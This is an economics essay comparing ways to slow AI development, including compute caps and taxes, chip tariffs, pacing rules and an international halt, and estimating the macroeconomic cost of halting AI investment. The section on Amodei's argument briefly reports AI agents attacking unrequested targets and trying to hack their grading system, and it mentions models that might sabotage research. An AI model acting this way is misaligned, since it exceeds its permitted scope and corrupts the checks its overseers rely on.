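Economists estimate the value of a statistical life from choices about small, familiar risks, such as the extra pay that people demand for dangerous jobs. Using that value is reasonable for a fall in risk as small as 0.06 percentage points, but it makes less sense for large risks. At $10 million a life, removing a 10% risk of death would be worth $1 million to each person, which is more than most people could ever pay.

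Extinction may also be much worse than the same number of separate deaths. In Jones's models, a 10% chance that everyone dies is as bad as the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases. He notes that many people would disagree. Growiec and Prettner suggest an evolutionary reason: a family or a species can recover from individual deaths by having children, but not from the death of everyone at once. If extinction is worse, the break-even figure should be lower than 0.06 points.

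However, statisticians can measure the death rates of dangerous jobs, while a recession's effect on AI risk is a guess based on other guesses. A person who would pay $5,900 for a known reduction in risk might reasonably refuse to pay it for such an uncertain one.

### Passing the test is not enough

Suppose the risk from AI is 10% and a 1.5-month delay lowers it by 1.1 percentage points. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth $110,000 per person. The recession that causes the delay costs $5,900 per person, so the delay appears to be worth far more than it costs.

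Now suppose that a limit on chip purchases would cause the same delay for $300 per person (an invented figure). The benefit is still $110,000, and a government that chose the recession instead would waste $5,600 per person. The benefit comes from the delay, so it doesn't justify choosing the recession over a less expensive way to cause the same delay. When so much is at stake, almost any measure that causes some delay will look better than doing nothing, even a very wasteful one.

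Economists have a general rule, often called the targeting principle, that a policy should act as close as possible to the source of the harm. Jagdish Bhagwati and V. K. Ramaswami made this argument about trade policy in 1963. If a country has a good reason to produce more steel, it can subsidize steelmakers or tax imported steel. Both raise production, but the tax also makes steel more expensive for everyone who uses it, a side effect the subsidy avoids.

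To delay AI by 1.5 months, a recession has to reduce chip purchases by 15% for two years. With data-center spending at $840 billion a year, a 15% cut comes to about $250 billion over the two years. The recession destroys $2.0 trillion of output, or about eight dollars for every dollar it keeps out of data centers. For the same $2.0 trillion, the United States could spend 1% of GDP a year on AI safety for six years. A tax on AI chips would both slow purchases and raise money, and Jones ends by asking whether such a tax should fund safety research.

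### Uniform and targeted lockdowns

In *Optimal Targeted Lockdowns in a Multi-Group SIR Model* (2020), Daron Acemoglu, Victor Chernozhukov, Iván Werning and Michael Whinston estimated the gains from targeting COVID-19 lockdowns by age. They divided American adults into three groups and assumed that the virus killed 0.1% of infected people aged 20 to 49, 1% of those aged 50 to 64 and 6% of those 65 or older. If everyone were equally likely to catch it, the oldest group would suffer about 80% of the deaths, although it makes up only a fifth of adults and produces well under a tenth of output.

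The economists then looked for the cheapest way to keep deaths to 0.2% of the adult population. The cheapest lockdown with the same rules for everyone cost about 37% of one year's GDP. Stricter rules for the oldest group reduced the cost to about 25%. Tailoring the rules further to each group saved little more.

The gain from targeting should be larger for AI. Even the uniform lockdown reduced infections directly by keeping people at home, whereas a recession affects AI only by reducing what companies can afford.

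In other ways, AI is harder to target. Officials can easily check a person's age, but they may not be able to tell which training runs are dangerous. The lockdown also restricted the people it protected most, who had their own reasons to stay at home, whereas a limit on AI restricts companies that expect to profit from it and so have more reason to look for ways around the limit.

### When a blunt measure could still win

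A blunt measure makes sense when officials can't identify the right target. In early 2020, governments had too few tests to find and isolate infected people, so they told nearly everyone to stay at home. Officials could face the same problem with AI if dangerous research no longer needed large data centers, or if companies could disguise it as ordinary computing.

But this would support a somewhat broader measure, such as a limit on all AI chips instead of only those used for certain models. It would justify a recession only if every narrower measure also failed, and even a recession might not stop cheap hidden research.

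Extensive evasion of a targeted control can also favor a blunt measure. In the invented example, each month of delay costs about a twentieth as much under the chip limit as it does through the recession. If companies evaded nine-tenths of the limit, each month of the remaining delay would still cost only half as much. The recession would become cheaper only if they evaded more than about 95% of the limit.

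That threshold is lower if evasion itself causes harm. Bostrom warns that a pause could drive AI work underground, or towards less scrupulous developers and less cooperative countries. A chip limit that moved half of all AI development to careless developers could be worse than no limit, even if it slowed the other half. A recession gives companies less reason to move or hide their work because it doesn't target them, but state-funded projects abroad could also largely continue through one.

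## Limits on computing power

A limit on compute can apply to the use of finished models, to training runs, to research, or to data centres and chips, and this choice largely determines what the limit slows. As felipecalerof notes, a government can cap or tax any of these, or regulate it in some other way, such as by requiring a licence.

### Caps on training runs

A cap on individual training runs limits the number of arithmetic operations used to train one model. Inspectors can calculate the total from the number of chips, their speed and the length of the run. For example, 100,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second when busy, and are busy 40% of the time, need about 290 days to perform 10²⁷ operations. Few buildings hold that many chips, so a run of this size is hard to hide. A company could split the run into stages and report each one separately, so the rule has to cover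 all the compute used to produce a model, including any earlier model it builds on. The cap would also apply to a harmless, specialised scientific model if it was large enough.

The bigger weakness is that such a cap does not limit the nine-tenths of research compute used for other work, such as experiments and generating artificial training data. That work leads to better methods, which produce stronger models within the same cap. If methods became twice as efficient every year, after three years a company could train a model that would once have needed eight times the permitted compute.

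The formula that Whitfill and colleagues use implies, roughly, that if training runs stopped growing but experiments kept growing at OpenAI's usual rate, the time horizon would lengthen at a little under half its usual pace. The slowdown might be larger, because some methods work only on big models. felipecalerof gives the example of training models to reason at length, which would have achieved little with a model as small as GPT-2.

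### Caps and taxes on research

For this reason, felipecalerof would limit the total compute a company uses for research each year. The proposal includes a hard cap, a tax that rises as a company approaches the cap, and a separate limit on single training runs. Small companies would pay nothing. A company could earn a higher cap by showing regulators it could handle faster progress safely, so companies would have a commercial reason to do safety research.

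The limit on single runs is partly meant to stop a company from using its whole allowance to train one enormous model. It also makes cheating harder, because one huge run is harder to relabel than a thousand small experiments.

Inspectors would need to know what the chips are doing, which is harder than counting them. They could first estimate research compute by subtracting the compute that serves customers from the total a company owns, then check the result against the company's own records. But a dishonest company could label research as customer service, and even an honest one would face unclear cases, such as how to classify the compute of a model that helps the finance department in the morning and writes training data in the afternoon. felipecalerof would count as research anything that the company controls and that benefits its research. That rule seems sensible, but it would also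 include a good deal of ordinary office work.

Companies could also split themselves into several legal entities, each with its own cap, unless regulators treated related firms as one.

A harder problem is that a cap on each company limits only the leaders. If the cap holds a leader at 100 units of research compute, a follower that has 25 units and doubles them every seven months will catch up in 14 months. With two companies at the frontier, each faces more pressure to put speed first, as in the racing model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues.

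If a university publishes a better training method, every company can adopt it without using any of its own computing allowance. felipecalerof concedes that this might require a cap on the whole field. Such a cap would affect universities and start-ups that pose little danger themselves, and would lose much of the advantage of a narrow measure.

### Fixing a price or a quantity

Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) gives the standard answer in economics to whether a regulator should use a cap or a tax. A tax fixes the price of an activity but leaves the quantity uncertain, and a cap does the reverse. If the regulator knew exactly how much companies valued compute, either could produce the same result. Since it doesn't, it has to decide whether it would be worse to get the price wrong or the quantity wrong.

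In the simplest version of Weitzman's model, the best tax beats the best cap by

σ² × (c − b) ÷ (2c²)

Here σ² measures how uncertain the regulator is about the value of compute, c is how fast the value of each additional unit falls as companies use more, and b is how fast the harm from each additional unit rises. If b is greater than c, the result is negative, so the cap is better.

Suppose a company that already uses q units of research compute values one more unit at v − q billion dollars. The regulator knows only that v is equally likely to be 12 or 16. Under a tax of $4 billion a unit, the company expands until another unit is worth $4 billion, so it uses 8 units if demand is weak (v = 12) and 12 if it is strong (v = 16). The table shows the average value of the compute minus the harm it does. Tax payments don't count as a loss, because the government receives them.

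| Rule | Units used (weak or strong demand) | Net benefit if using more than 10 units does $100 billion of harm | Net benefit if every unit does $4 billion of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax of $4 billion a unit | 8 or 12 | $42 billion | $52 billion |
| Tax of $6 billion a unit | 6 or 10 | $82 billion | $50 billion |
| Cap of 10 units | 10 | $90 billion | $50 billion |

The cap works much better than either tax when harm jumps at a threshold. Under the lower tax, the company crosses the threshold half the time. The higher tax prevents this, but it cuts computing too much when demand is weak. When harm rises steadily, the lower tax does better than the cap by $2 billion, which matches the formula's result when σ² is 4, c is 1 and b is zero.

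This supports felipecalerof's proposal to use caps against a loss of control, which either happens or doesn't, and taxes against harms that grow gradually, such as disruption to jobs. It also supports combining caps and taxes. If compute causes both kinds of harm in the table, a $4 billion tax with a cap of 10 gives $51 billion, slightly more than the cap alone.

However, the example assumes that the regulator knows where the threshold is. If harm jumps above 8 units instead, a cap of 10 lets the company exceed the threshold every time, and the net benefit is minus $10 billion. The $4 billion tax still gives a net benefit of $42 billion. Nobody knows where the threshold for AI is, so a cap has to be well below the best guess, which makes it more expensive.

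A fixed tax on computing power slows companies less each year, because their willingness to pay tends to rise. It also lets the highest bidders continue, and these may be the companies doing the most dangerous research. Tradable permits would have the same flaw. They work for carbon emissions because a ton of carbon does the same damage whoever emits it, but the risk from a computing operation differs between a frontier lab and a start-up.

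### Taxes on use, chip tariffs and data-centre halts

A tax on the use of AI models would be fairly easy to collect, because companies already measure what they sell. But it would slow research only indirectly, by reducing revenue. A tax on sales would not cover the agents that a lab runs for its own researchers, while customers such as translators and hospitals would pay it in full.

felipecalerof supports such a tax mainly as a way to slow job losses, with a higher rate for more capable models. Inspectors would then have to rank models by capability, for which there is no exact measure. The tax could not go very high either, since customers could switch to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines.

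Customs officers alone could enforce a chip tariff. If chips make up 60% of the cost of a data centre (an assumed share), a 25% tariff on them would make data centres 15% more expensive. If companies kept their combined budgets at $840 billion a year, they would get 13% less capacity. Over two years, this would delay AI by about 1.3 months, calculated the same way as for the reference recession. The government would collect about $110 billion a year.

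Companies could avoid the tariff by putting the chips in data centres abroad and using them from the United States. They could also spend more. If officials wrote the tariff too broadly, it would raise the price of cars and phones.

A halt to new data centres is even easier to check, since nobody can hide a building that uses as much power as a city. But felipecalerof points out that it would also hit harmless systems such as AlphaFold and slow the spread of weaker AI, from which institutions can learn what they need to change before stronger models arrive.

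Stopping construction might not even slow research at first. The lab in Gan's model could nearly double its research compute by turning customers away, enough to keep research growing at OpenAI's usual pace for about six and a half months. A lab that needs revenue would not turn away all its customers, but one that expected a breakthrough might turn away some. Companies could also put newer chips into existing buildings.

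### Four ways to pace a frontier lab

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build tools that could slow AI if necessary (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). About a week later, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* set out four options. Most of them control how labs use the compute they have, rather than how much they can buy.

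The simplest limit is a temporary pause, which the government could enforce by making companies use all their compute to serve customers. Auditors would only have to check that nothing else was running. Companies could prepare by generating training data in advance, and their staff could still find ways to run existing models more cheaply.

A longer-lasting option sets minimum shares, for example 70% of compute for customers and 25% for safety research, which leaves 5% for making models more capable. Auditors would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, so the project would require companies to publish nearly all the results and code from the safety share. A company that used the safety share for capability research would pay the whole cost and share the benefits with its rivals. The safety share would start at about 5%, in case the rule didn't work, and rise later. Companies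 would also have to agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on their customers' data. Otherwise an outside firm could do their research for them and count as a customer.

Instead of meeting minimum shares, companies could use only models at least nine months old to help with AI research. This would delay when a model helping with that research becomes capable enough to sabotage it or pass its own goals to its successor. It would also slow fast progress more than slow progress, so people who doubt that AI will soon improve itself rapidly would have less reason to object. Auditors would have to judge from a model's activity whether it was helping with AI research.

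The project would prefer to limit risk directly, if regulators could make that work, for example by capping the chance of existential catastrophe at 1% per company per month. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the risk. Companies could then go faster when they had good evidence of safety, and would have a reason to choose safer designs even if these were much less efficient. But companies would pressure the assessors, and a hostile government could use their judgments to punish a company it disliked. A fixed share of compute is harder to abuse this way.

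A limit of 1% a month is also very loose. US aviation rules allow a catastrophic failure about once in a billion flight hours, and 1% a month is about 14,000 times that rate. The project derives its limit from an example in which regulation cuts the total risk from 75% to 40%. Three companies at the limit would create a total risk of about 42% over 18 months. If regulation stretched the dangerous period to 30 months, the total would be almost 60%, so a slower schedule would need a lower monthly limit.

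Gan connects these options to Weitzman's argument. A limit on risk fixes the level of danger but can cause a longer or shorter delay, while minimum shares and lags set the dates in advance and let the danger vary. If safety research is half as productive as Gan assumes, the risk limit causes a delay of 25 months instead of 12. A regulator with a foreign rival a year behind would probably have to abandon the limit.

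Gan also tests the rules under ten sets of assumptions about safety research, adjusting each to use the same one-year lead.

| Rule | Change in the risk of catastrophe (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Minimum shares for customers and safety | Falls by 15 to 71 |
| Pause, with the freed compute going to safety research | Falls by 21 to 68 |
| Lag on models used for research | Between a rise of 12 and a fall of 36 |
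| Monthly risk limit | Between a rise of 24 and a fall of 74 |

The first two are more reliable because they move compute into safety research early. But if that research achieves nothing, minimum shares raise the risk by 5.4 points and the lag raises it by 16.8, because dangerous models are in use for longer.

### Amodei's argument for pacing

Amodei, the best-known advocate of pacing, heads Anthropic, one of the companies it would slow. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for slowing AI progress. The first is that progress has sped up sharply since the summer, mainly because AI helps to build its successors. The second is an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system that graded them. The damage was small, but Amodei worries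 that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers.

He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He thinks an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk if researchers spent it on making AI follow human intentions. This is close to felipecalerof's argument about the critical window.

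Amodei's plan begins with placing outside evaluators in each company, then moves to limits agreed among companies in democratic countries, and finally to talks with authoritarian governments. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for a law, including a speed limit on AI that improves AI. The technology writer Parekh (2026) explains in *AI* that a company would have to wait before using a much stronger model to develop the next one, but could use it for safety research immediately.

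Amodei recommends that labs wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model for capability research, but Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). If a lab finished a better model every four months, a 14-day wait would keep its newest model out of this research 12% of the time, compared with 50% to 75% under Amodei's recommendation. During the wait, the lab could continue the research with its previous model. Anthropic also delayed the start of its next large training run by at least six weeks.

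Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but asks why the industry should regulate itself and points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for slowing it. This suggests judging the plan by what it forces Anthropic to give up, which so far is only a few weeks, though it doesn't show that Amodei is wrong about the danger. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) contrasted METR's finding about Anthropic's speed-up with Amodei's calls to slow down.

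### An international halt

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded, wants governments to stop the development of more capable AI altogether. It argues that nobody knows how to give a superintelligence safe goals, and that a superintelligence without them would probably kill everyone, whichever country built it. In MIRI's view, a national limit would therefore only change who causes the disaster. MIRI also argues that the world should stop well before research becomes fatal, because nobody can say when that would happen.

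In 2025, Aaron Scher and colleagues at MIRI drafted a treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about three times what GPT-3 took in 2020, and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Owners of more than 16 advanced chips (Nvidia H100s or the equivalent) would have to keep them in monitored buildings. People could keep using existing models. The treaty would also ban research that makes dangerous AI easier to build, because better methods would otherwise let developers build it without exceeding the training limit.

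The limit is as low as 16 chips so that inspectors have time to find a hidden cluster. At the speed assumed earlier, 16 chips need about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations, 100 chips need about 290 days, and 10,000 need three days. The LessWrong post *AI breakout time* borrows this approach from the old nuclear deal with Iran, which aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from a bomb.

Some international plans are milder. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose a "Compute Pause Button" that would cut off access to compute before anyone could train a dangerously powerful system. The AI Futures Project wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, partly by slowing research and making labs more open, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The project estimates that the United States can slow down alone for about a year before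 China catches up, whereas an agreement could allow a slowdown of years or even decades.

Amodei calls a halt infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build AI first and because AI will bring great benefits. The concern about other states matters less if they join a treaty that works, which depends heavily on verification. The AI Futures Project warns that without preparation, an international pause might require each country to temporarily switch off most of its AI chips. Enforcement could also be dangerous. Yudkowsky wrote in 2023 that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, and a country that believed AI was safe would see that as an unprovoked attack.

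The disagreement about benefits comes from a disagreement about risk. Amodei thinks careful developers can build AI safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. If MIRI is right about the danger, nobody would live to enjoy the benefits that a halt would give up.

### Direct costs

Every measure that works delays better AI models. A month of delay postpones the same medical advances and economic growth whether a cap on computing power or a recession causes it, but the other direct harms of a cap and a recession differ considerably.

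| Measure | Research given up | Price of AI services | Administration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on single training runs | The largest models | Little change | Checks on a few large runs |
| Cap and tax on research | Larger models and better methods | Could fall if companies sell the freed compute | Auditors inside every leading lab |
| Tax on use | Some, through lost revenue | Rises by up to the tax | Billing records, and capability tests if the rate varies |
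| Chip tariff | Some of everything | Rises | Customs checks |
| Data-centre halt | Depends on what labs do with existing chips | Rises as demand grows | Building inspections |
| International halt | Nearly all frontier research | Little change for existing models | Tracking of chips worldwide |

Customers could gain from a limit on research. Under the AI Futures Project's minimum shares, they would get 70% of a lab's compute instead of the 45% in Gan's model, but they would wait longer for better AI models.

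Auditors would be cheap by the industry's standards. If five companies each had 50 auditors at $500,000 a year apiece, they would cost $125 million a year, or 0.015% of annual spending on data centres. Keeping track of chips around the world would cost far more.

The chip tariff would leave companies with about $110 billion less data-centre capacity a year. They valued that capacity at no less than its original price, since they had planned to buy it, but at no more than 15% above that, since they gave it up when the price rose. The net loss therefore averages about 7.5% of $110 billion, or $8 billion a year. Over two years that comes to roughly $50 per American, compared with $5,900 per person for the reference recession, which causes a delay of about the same length.

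The true cost of the tariff is probably higher, because customers may get much more out of AI than they pay for it. But even a loss ten times the estimate would be only $500 per person. The estimate also assumes that the builders and suppliers who lose work soon find other work, which they might not, because AI investment is now such a large part of the economy.

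## Whether a halt to AI investment would cause a recession

A halt to AI investment would probably slow the US economy without causing a recession. Most of the equipment comes from abroad, so the lost building work in the US would be too small to cause one. A crash in AI shares is the bigger danger and could cause a recession if it were bad enough.

Many opponents of targeted controls expect a much worse outcome. Larry Fink, who runs BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, told CNBC in October 2026 that if the country imposed a moratorium on data centres, "we will be in a recession" (Faridi, 2026, *BlackRock’s Larry Fink Warns That Halting AI Data Center Construction Could Trigger*). If Fink is right, a moratorium could cost about as much as a deliberate recession.

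### Where the claim comes from

In September 2025 the Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that without investment in data centres and information technology, US GDP would have grown at an annual rate of only 0.1% in the first half of that year (Fortune, 2025). Salon's *The double-edged sword of AI data centers* expresses the same result as a share, attributing 92% of growth to AI.

A category's contribution to growth is its share of GDP multiplied by its own growth rate. Furman's figures imply that GDP grew at roughly 1.25%, with about 1.15 points coming from technology investment. That investment was only 4% of GDP, so it must have been growing by about 30% a year. Subtracting the 1.15 points leaves growth of roughly 0.1%. Columbia Business School's *The data center dilemma* quotes Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a finance professor, who takes a similar view: "We'd basically be in a recession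 right now without data centers."

Furman did not draw that conclusion. He said that without the boom, interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower, and other industries would have grown more. The subtraction leaves out both this effect and imports.

### Imported equipment

To calculate GDP, statisticians add up spending and then subtract imports. If a company buys a $100 server from Taiwan, investment rises by $100 and imports rise by $100, so GDP doesn't change. If the company stops buying those imported servers, GDP doesn't change either.

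Furman estimates that imports account for close to 90% of the boom's spending on computers, 80% of its spending on communications equipment and only 10% of its spending on construction. He assumes an overall import share of 75% and says the trade data suggest it could be higher.

Other economists are less sure how much of the equipment is imported. Bivens, in *An Overview of the Macroeconomics of AI in the U.S.*, says only that a third or more could come from abroad, and the Economic Policy Institute's *How AI spending is impacting the U.S. economy* calls the import share an open question. If the share were one third, the domestic part of the spending would be nearly three times as large as Furman assumes.

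### Where the workers and money would go

In *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, Yglesias (2026) answers a reader who feared that slowing AI would badly damage the economy. He calls simply subtracting AI investment from the economy "partial equilibrium thinking", meaning that it changes one thing while holding everything else fixed. He argues that the resources now going into AI would not otherwise sit idle.

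If AI investment halted, electricians could wire blocks of flats instead of data centres, and money that would have gone to chip buyers could go to other borrowers, probably at a lower interest rate. If data centres have been crowding out homebuilding, as the economist Neil Dutta feared in Fortune (2025), a halt should help homebuilders.

This takes time, though. Developers need land and permits before they can hire the electrician, who may live in another state. It also works best when the economy is near full capacity, because employers elsewhere are then short of workers. In a weak economy, more of the freed workers would stay unemployed. The economy was roughly at full capacity in late 2026, when by Furman's account it was at what the Federal Reserve considers full employment and inflation was above target.

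### Furman's simulation

To allow for both effects, Furman used FRB/US, a 284-equation model of the American economy that the Fed's staff have used for forecasting since 1996. Chinn (2026), in *Furman and FRB/US on the AI Boom’s Impact*, recommends the exercise to anyone who wants a "more general equilibrium view", in which interest rates and other spending also adjust.

Furman measured how far spending on data centres and their equipment had risen above its 2015–2022 trend. The excess began in mid-2024 and reached 1.3% of GDP by the third quarter of 2026. He then put this excess into the model, with three-quarters of it spent on imports and the Fed setting interest rates in response to inflation and output. In a second run, he added the rise in share prices.

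| Scenario | Effect on GDP | Effect on unemployment (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Building alone, by late 2026 | +0.3% | −0.1 |
| Building and higher share prices, by late 2026 | +0.6% | −0.3 |
| Building alone, by the end of 2028, if the excess levels off at 1.6% of GDP | +0.45% | −0.25 |
| Building alone, by the end of 2028, if the excess keeps growing by 0.5% of GDP a year | +0.7% | −0.35 |

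The first result is close to the quarter of the spending that stays in the country, about 0.33% of GDP. Newly hired workers add to demand by spending their wages, but the Fed responds by raising interest rates, which presumably reduces demand by about the same amount.

If the boom ended and the gains in AI shares disappeared, the effects in the model would roughly reverse, but faster. Growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter point lower in the second, which Furman calls "nothing resembling a recession".

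Output would then be 0.5% below its previous path in the first year and 0.75% below it in the second, a total loss of 1.25% of one year's GDP. That is about $420 billion, or $1,200 per American, which is about a fifth of the reference recession's $2.0 trillion, or $5,900 per American.

The $420 billion figure may overstate the loss in one respect, because the boom has pushed output above the level the economy can sustain, and the Fed would eventually have brought it back down. But the figure covers only two years. If output stayed 0.75% lower, each further year would add $250 billion to the loss.

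Furman also reverses only the *excess* spending. All spending on data centres and their equipment comes to about 2.5% of GDP, so a complete halt would remove nearly twice as much. Scaling up the building effect while holding the share-price effect constant gives a loss of about $610 billion, still less than a third of the cost of the reference recession.

Most targeted controls would be much milder than that. The reference recession delays AI by 1.5 months if it cuts chip purchases by 15% for two years. A legal limit that cut all data-centre spending by 15% would reduce GDP by about $60 billion over two years at Furman's ratio, or by about $120 billion if share prices fell in proportion. That is $170 to $340 per person. The $300 used earlier was an invented figure, but it falls within this range.

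Capital Economics, a forecasting firm, reached a similar result using a different method. Its chief economist, Neil Shearing, estimated that a pullback in AI investment would reduce US growth by about 0.3 percentage points, according to EconoTimes' *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession* (2026). His colleague Stephen Brown pointed out that data centres take so long to build that work in progress would continue even if companies planned fewer new ones. That would soften the effect of a ban on new projects, but not of an order to stop work on existing sites. The firm also expects AI investment to fall in 2028 anyway. If it does, a control introduced then would cause only part of the loss.

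Furman warns that FRB/US is "just one model, not the definitive truth". In his simulations, people form expectations from past patterns, so the model is poorly suited to predicting a panic. He thinks most of the risk lies in the stock market.

### If share prices crash

Econbrowser's *An AI Boom Reversal* (2026) uses an estimate that each dollar of lost share wealth reduces consumption by 2.7 cents. MacCarthy and Klaus's *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers* (2026) puts the loss from the market fall of early November 2026 at about $3 trillion. At 2.7 cents per dollar, a loss of that size would reduce consumption by $81 billion, or about a third of a percent. Consumption had grown by 2.5% over the previous year, so it would keep growing.

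Bivens considers a larger fall in share prices. Early in 2026, investors were paying about $40 for each dollar of company earnings. If that dropped to $30, slightly above the long-run average, households would lose about $10 trillion. Assuming they cut spending by 2 cents for each dollar lost, spending would fall by $200 billion, or 0.65% of GDP. That alone probably wouldn't push a healthy economy into recession. But if the support from share prices and from AI investment both vanished quickly, he thinks the combined loss could come close to 1% of GDP, which might be enough to cause one.

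The Economist's *How AI setback, high valuations, falling stocks, weak consumer demand could spark* is even more pessimistic. It estimates that a stock-market fall like the dot-com crash would cut household wealth by 8% and consumer spending by 1.6% of GDP, enough to cause a recession. The loss of AI investment would matter far less, again because so many of the chips are imported from Taiwan.

The rule of 2 or 3 cents may also be out of date. *Downside Risk to the Stock Market and Consumption* (Mitra and Rapach, 2026) finds that consumption has become more sensitive to share prices over time. The paper models falls of 25%, 35% and 50% in the S&P 500 and projects drops in consumption "sizable by historical standards".

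The richest Americans own most of the shares, so they would suffer most of the direct losses. But they also do much of the spending, and Servaas Storm, an economist whom Salon interviewed about a moratorium, expects other people to lose their jobs when the rich spend less, especially in leisure industries.

### A two-year pause

An investor who writes about markets under the name "Bayesian Investor" modeled how share prices would respond to an international AI pause lasting from the start of 2028 to 2030. During the pause, spending on training falls by 90% and AI capability advances at a fifth of its usual speed. In the central case, the S&P 500 immediately falls by 27.8%, then recovers some of that loss within a year.

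| Shares | Immediate fall | Fall after one year |
|---|---|---|
| Leading AI labs | 69% | 64% |
| Chipmakers | 56% | 50% |
| Large cloud companies | 34% | 24% |
| Companies outside AI | 12% | 0.6% |
| S&P 500 | 27.8% | 17.6% |

In the model, the S&P 500 falls by 27.5% if the pause lasts one year and 29.6% if it lasts four, so the length of the pause makes little difference. Much of the fall seems to come from the regulation assumed to follow the pause, which holds progress to half its unrestricted rate and leaves AI companies with revenue of $26 trillion in 2040 instead of $201 trillion.

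That second number is about six times current US GDP. It depends on the assumption that, without a pause, investors in 2028 would expect economic growth to reach 30% a year by 2040. If they expected slower growth, share prices would reflect less optimism, and a pause would lower them less. The investor describes some of the assumptions as fairly arbitrary, and varying two of them together gives falls of 19% to 36%.

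One commenter fairly objected that the analysis confuses the market with the economy. A fall in share prices mostly means that investors expect smaller future profits, not that output has fallen. In the model, the S&P 500 loses $20 trillion at first and is still down $12.7 trillion after a year. If people cut their spending by only 2.7 cents for each dollar lost, consumption would fall by at most $540 billion, or 1.6% of today's GDP, and then recover to about 1% of GDP below its old path. The effect on American spending would be smaller because foreigners own some of the shares.

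A recession that delayed AI as much would bring down the same shares, along with everybody else's.

### Debt

A crash does more damage when people have borrowed to buy the things that lose value. Bivens compares the crashes of 2001 and 2008. Internet companies had raised money mainly by selling shares, so when they failed in 2001, the losses fell largely on shareholders. Home buyers and banks had borrowed heavily before 2008, so when house prices fell, one firm's unpaid debts caused other firms to fail.

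Early in 2026 Bivens saw little to worry about, because technology companies were paying for most of their data centres out of profits, but this has since changed. Fortune (2026) reported that the investment bank Morgan Stanley projected nearly $3 trillion of AI infrastructure investment worldwide through 2028, about half of which would need outside money. AI-linked borrowing was on course to exceed $800 billion in 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Fed's Bowman Warns Disappointing AI Returns Could Trigger Equity Correction* (2026). Michelle Bowman, the Fed official in charge of bank supervision, said that complicated financing made it hard to tell who would lose money if a borrower failed to pay.

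Van Nieuwerburgh makes the same point about private credit (lending by investment funds instead of banks). In October 2025 the economist Jared Bernstein, a former adviser to President Biden, said on KAXE (2025), a public radio station, that there was "no question" a burst AI bubble could trigger a recession. A year later he told Krugman (2026), in *bubbel trubbel*, that borrowing had become an added worry.

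The risk of a recession depends partly on which control a government chooses. A cap on research would let data centres keep earning money from customers, so their owners could probably keep paying their debts. A ban on construction could make finished data centres more valuable, since nobody could build competing ones, but lenders to half-built projects might lose nearly everything. An international shutdown of most chips would carry the greatest risk, because very few borrowers would have any income.

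Delaying a halt would make it riskier. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* (2026) reports Van Nieuwerburgh's projection that the AI buildout will cost $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032, an average of 3.63% of GDP a year. If it is right, a halt in 2030 would remove a larger part of the economy than a halt today and leave more debt behind.

### Taiwan and South Korea

Imports would limit the loss to American GDP, but only because the countries that export the equipment would bear it instead. Capital Economics expects Taiwan and South Korea, which supply much of the equipment, to suffer more than the United States.

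Three-quarters of Furman's excess spending is about $330 billion a year. Over two years, foreign suppliers would lose roughly $650 billion in sales, more than the $420 billion that the United States would lose. Some suppliers would find other customers, and they spend part of the money on designs and parts from elsewhere, including from American firms. Still, counting foreign losses in full could put the cost of a halt at up to $1.1 trillion. That is over half the $2.0 trillion cost of the reference recession, although the recession figure leaves out foreign losses.

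### The worst case

The estimates for the United States look like this:

| Estimate | What goes wrong | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Capital Economics | AI investment falls back | 0.3 points of growth |
| Furman | The boom and the gains in AI shares both reverse | 0.5 points of growth, then 0.25 |
| Bivens | Both reverse quickly, with the figures rounded up | About 1% of GDP |
| The Economist | Shares fall as they did after the dot-com boom | 1.6% of GDP |
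| Reference recession | Output falls across the economy | 4% of GDP, then 2% |

A complete stop to building would cut GDP by about 0.6%, which brings the total loss to 2.2% when combined with The Economist's share crash. A summary of press estimates by Observatorio Global UDLAP, a university research site in Mexico, gives a similar upper limit. It estimates that a 20% to 30% fall in share prices would take up to 1.5 points off growth, and that slower AI investment would take off another 0.5 to 1 point. With losses of that size, an economy that would otherwise have grown by about 2% would stop growing or shrink slightly. So Fink could turn out to be right, even though the usual argument about construction is wrong.

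If output stayed 2.2% lower for two years, the loss would be about $1.5 trillion, or three-quarters of the cost of the reference recession. However, a halt would delay AI for much longer than the recession would. If companies bought no new chips for two years, the delay would be 24 months in the compute-only model and about 12 months in the version in which AI multiplies research labor. (Labs could shorten either delay by moving chips from customers to research.) Each month of delay would therefore cost between $25 billion (the $610 billion loss and a 24-month delay) and $125 billion (the $1.5 trillion loss and a 12-month delay). In the reference recession, each month of delay would cost over $1.3 trillion if chip purchases fell by 15%.

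A financial crisis on the scale of 2008 could raise the cost of a halt well above these figures. But a halt that delayed AI by 12 months would have to cost about $16 trillion, nearly half of a year's GDP, before each month of delay cost as much as a month gained through the recession.

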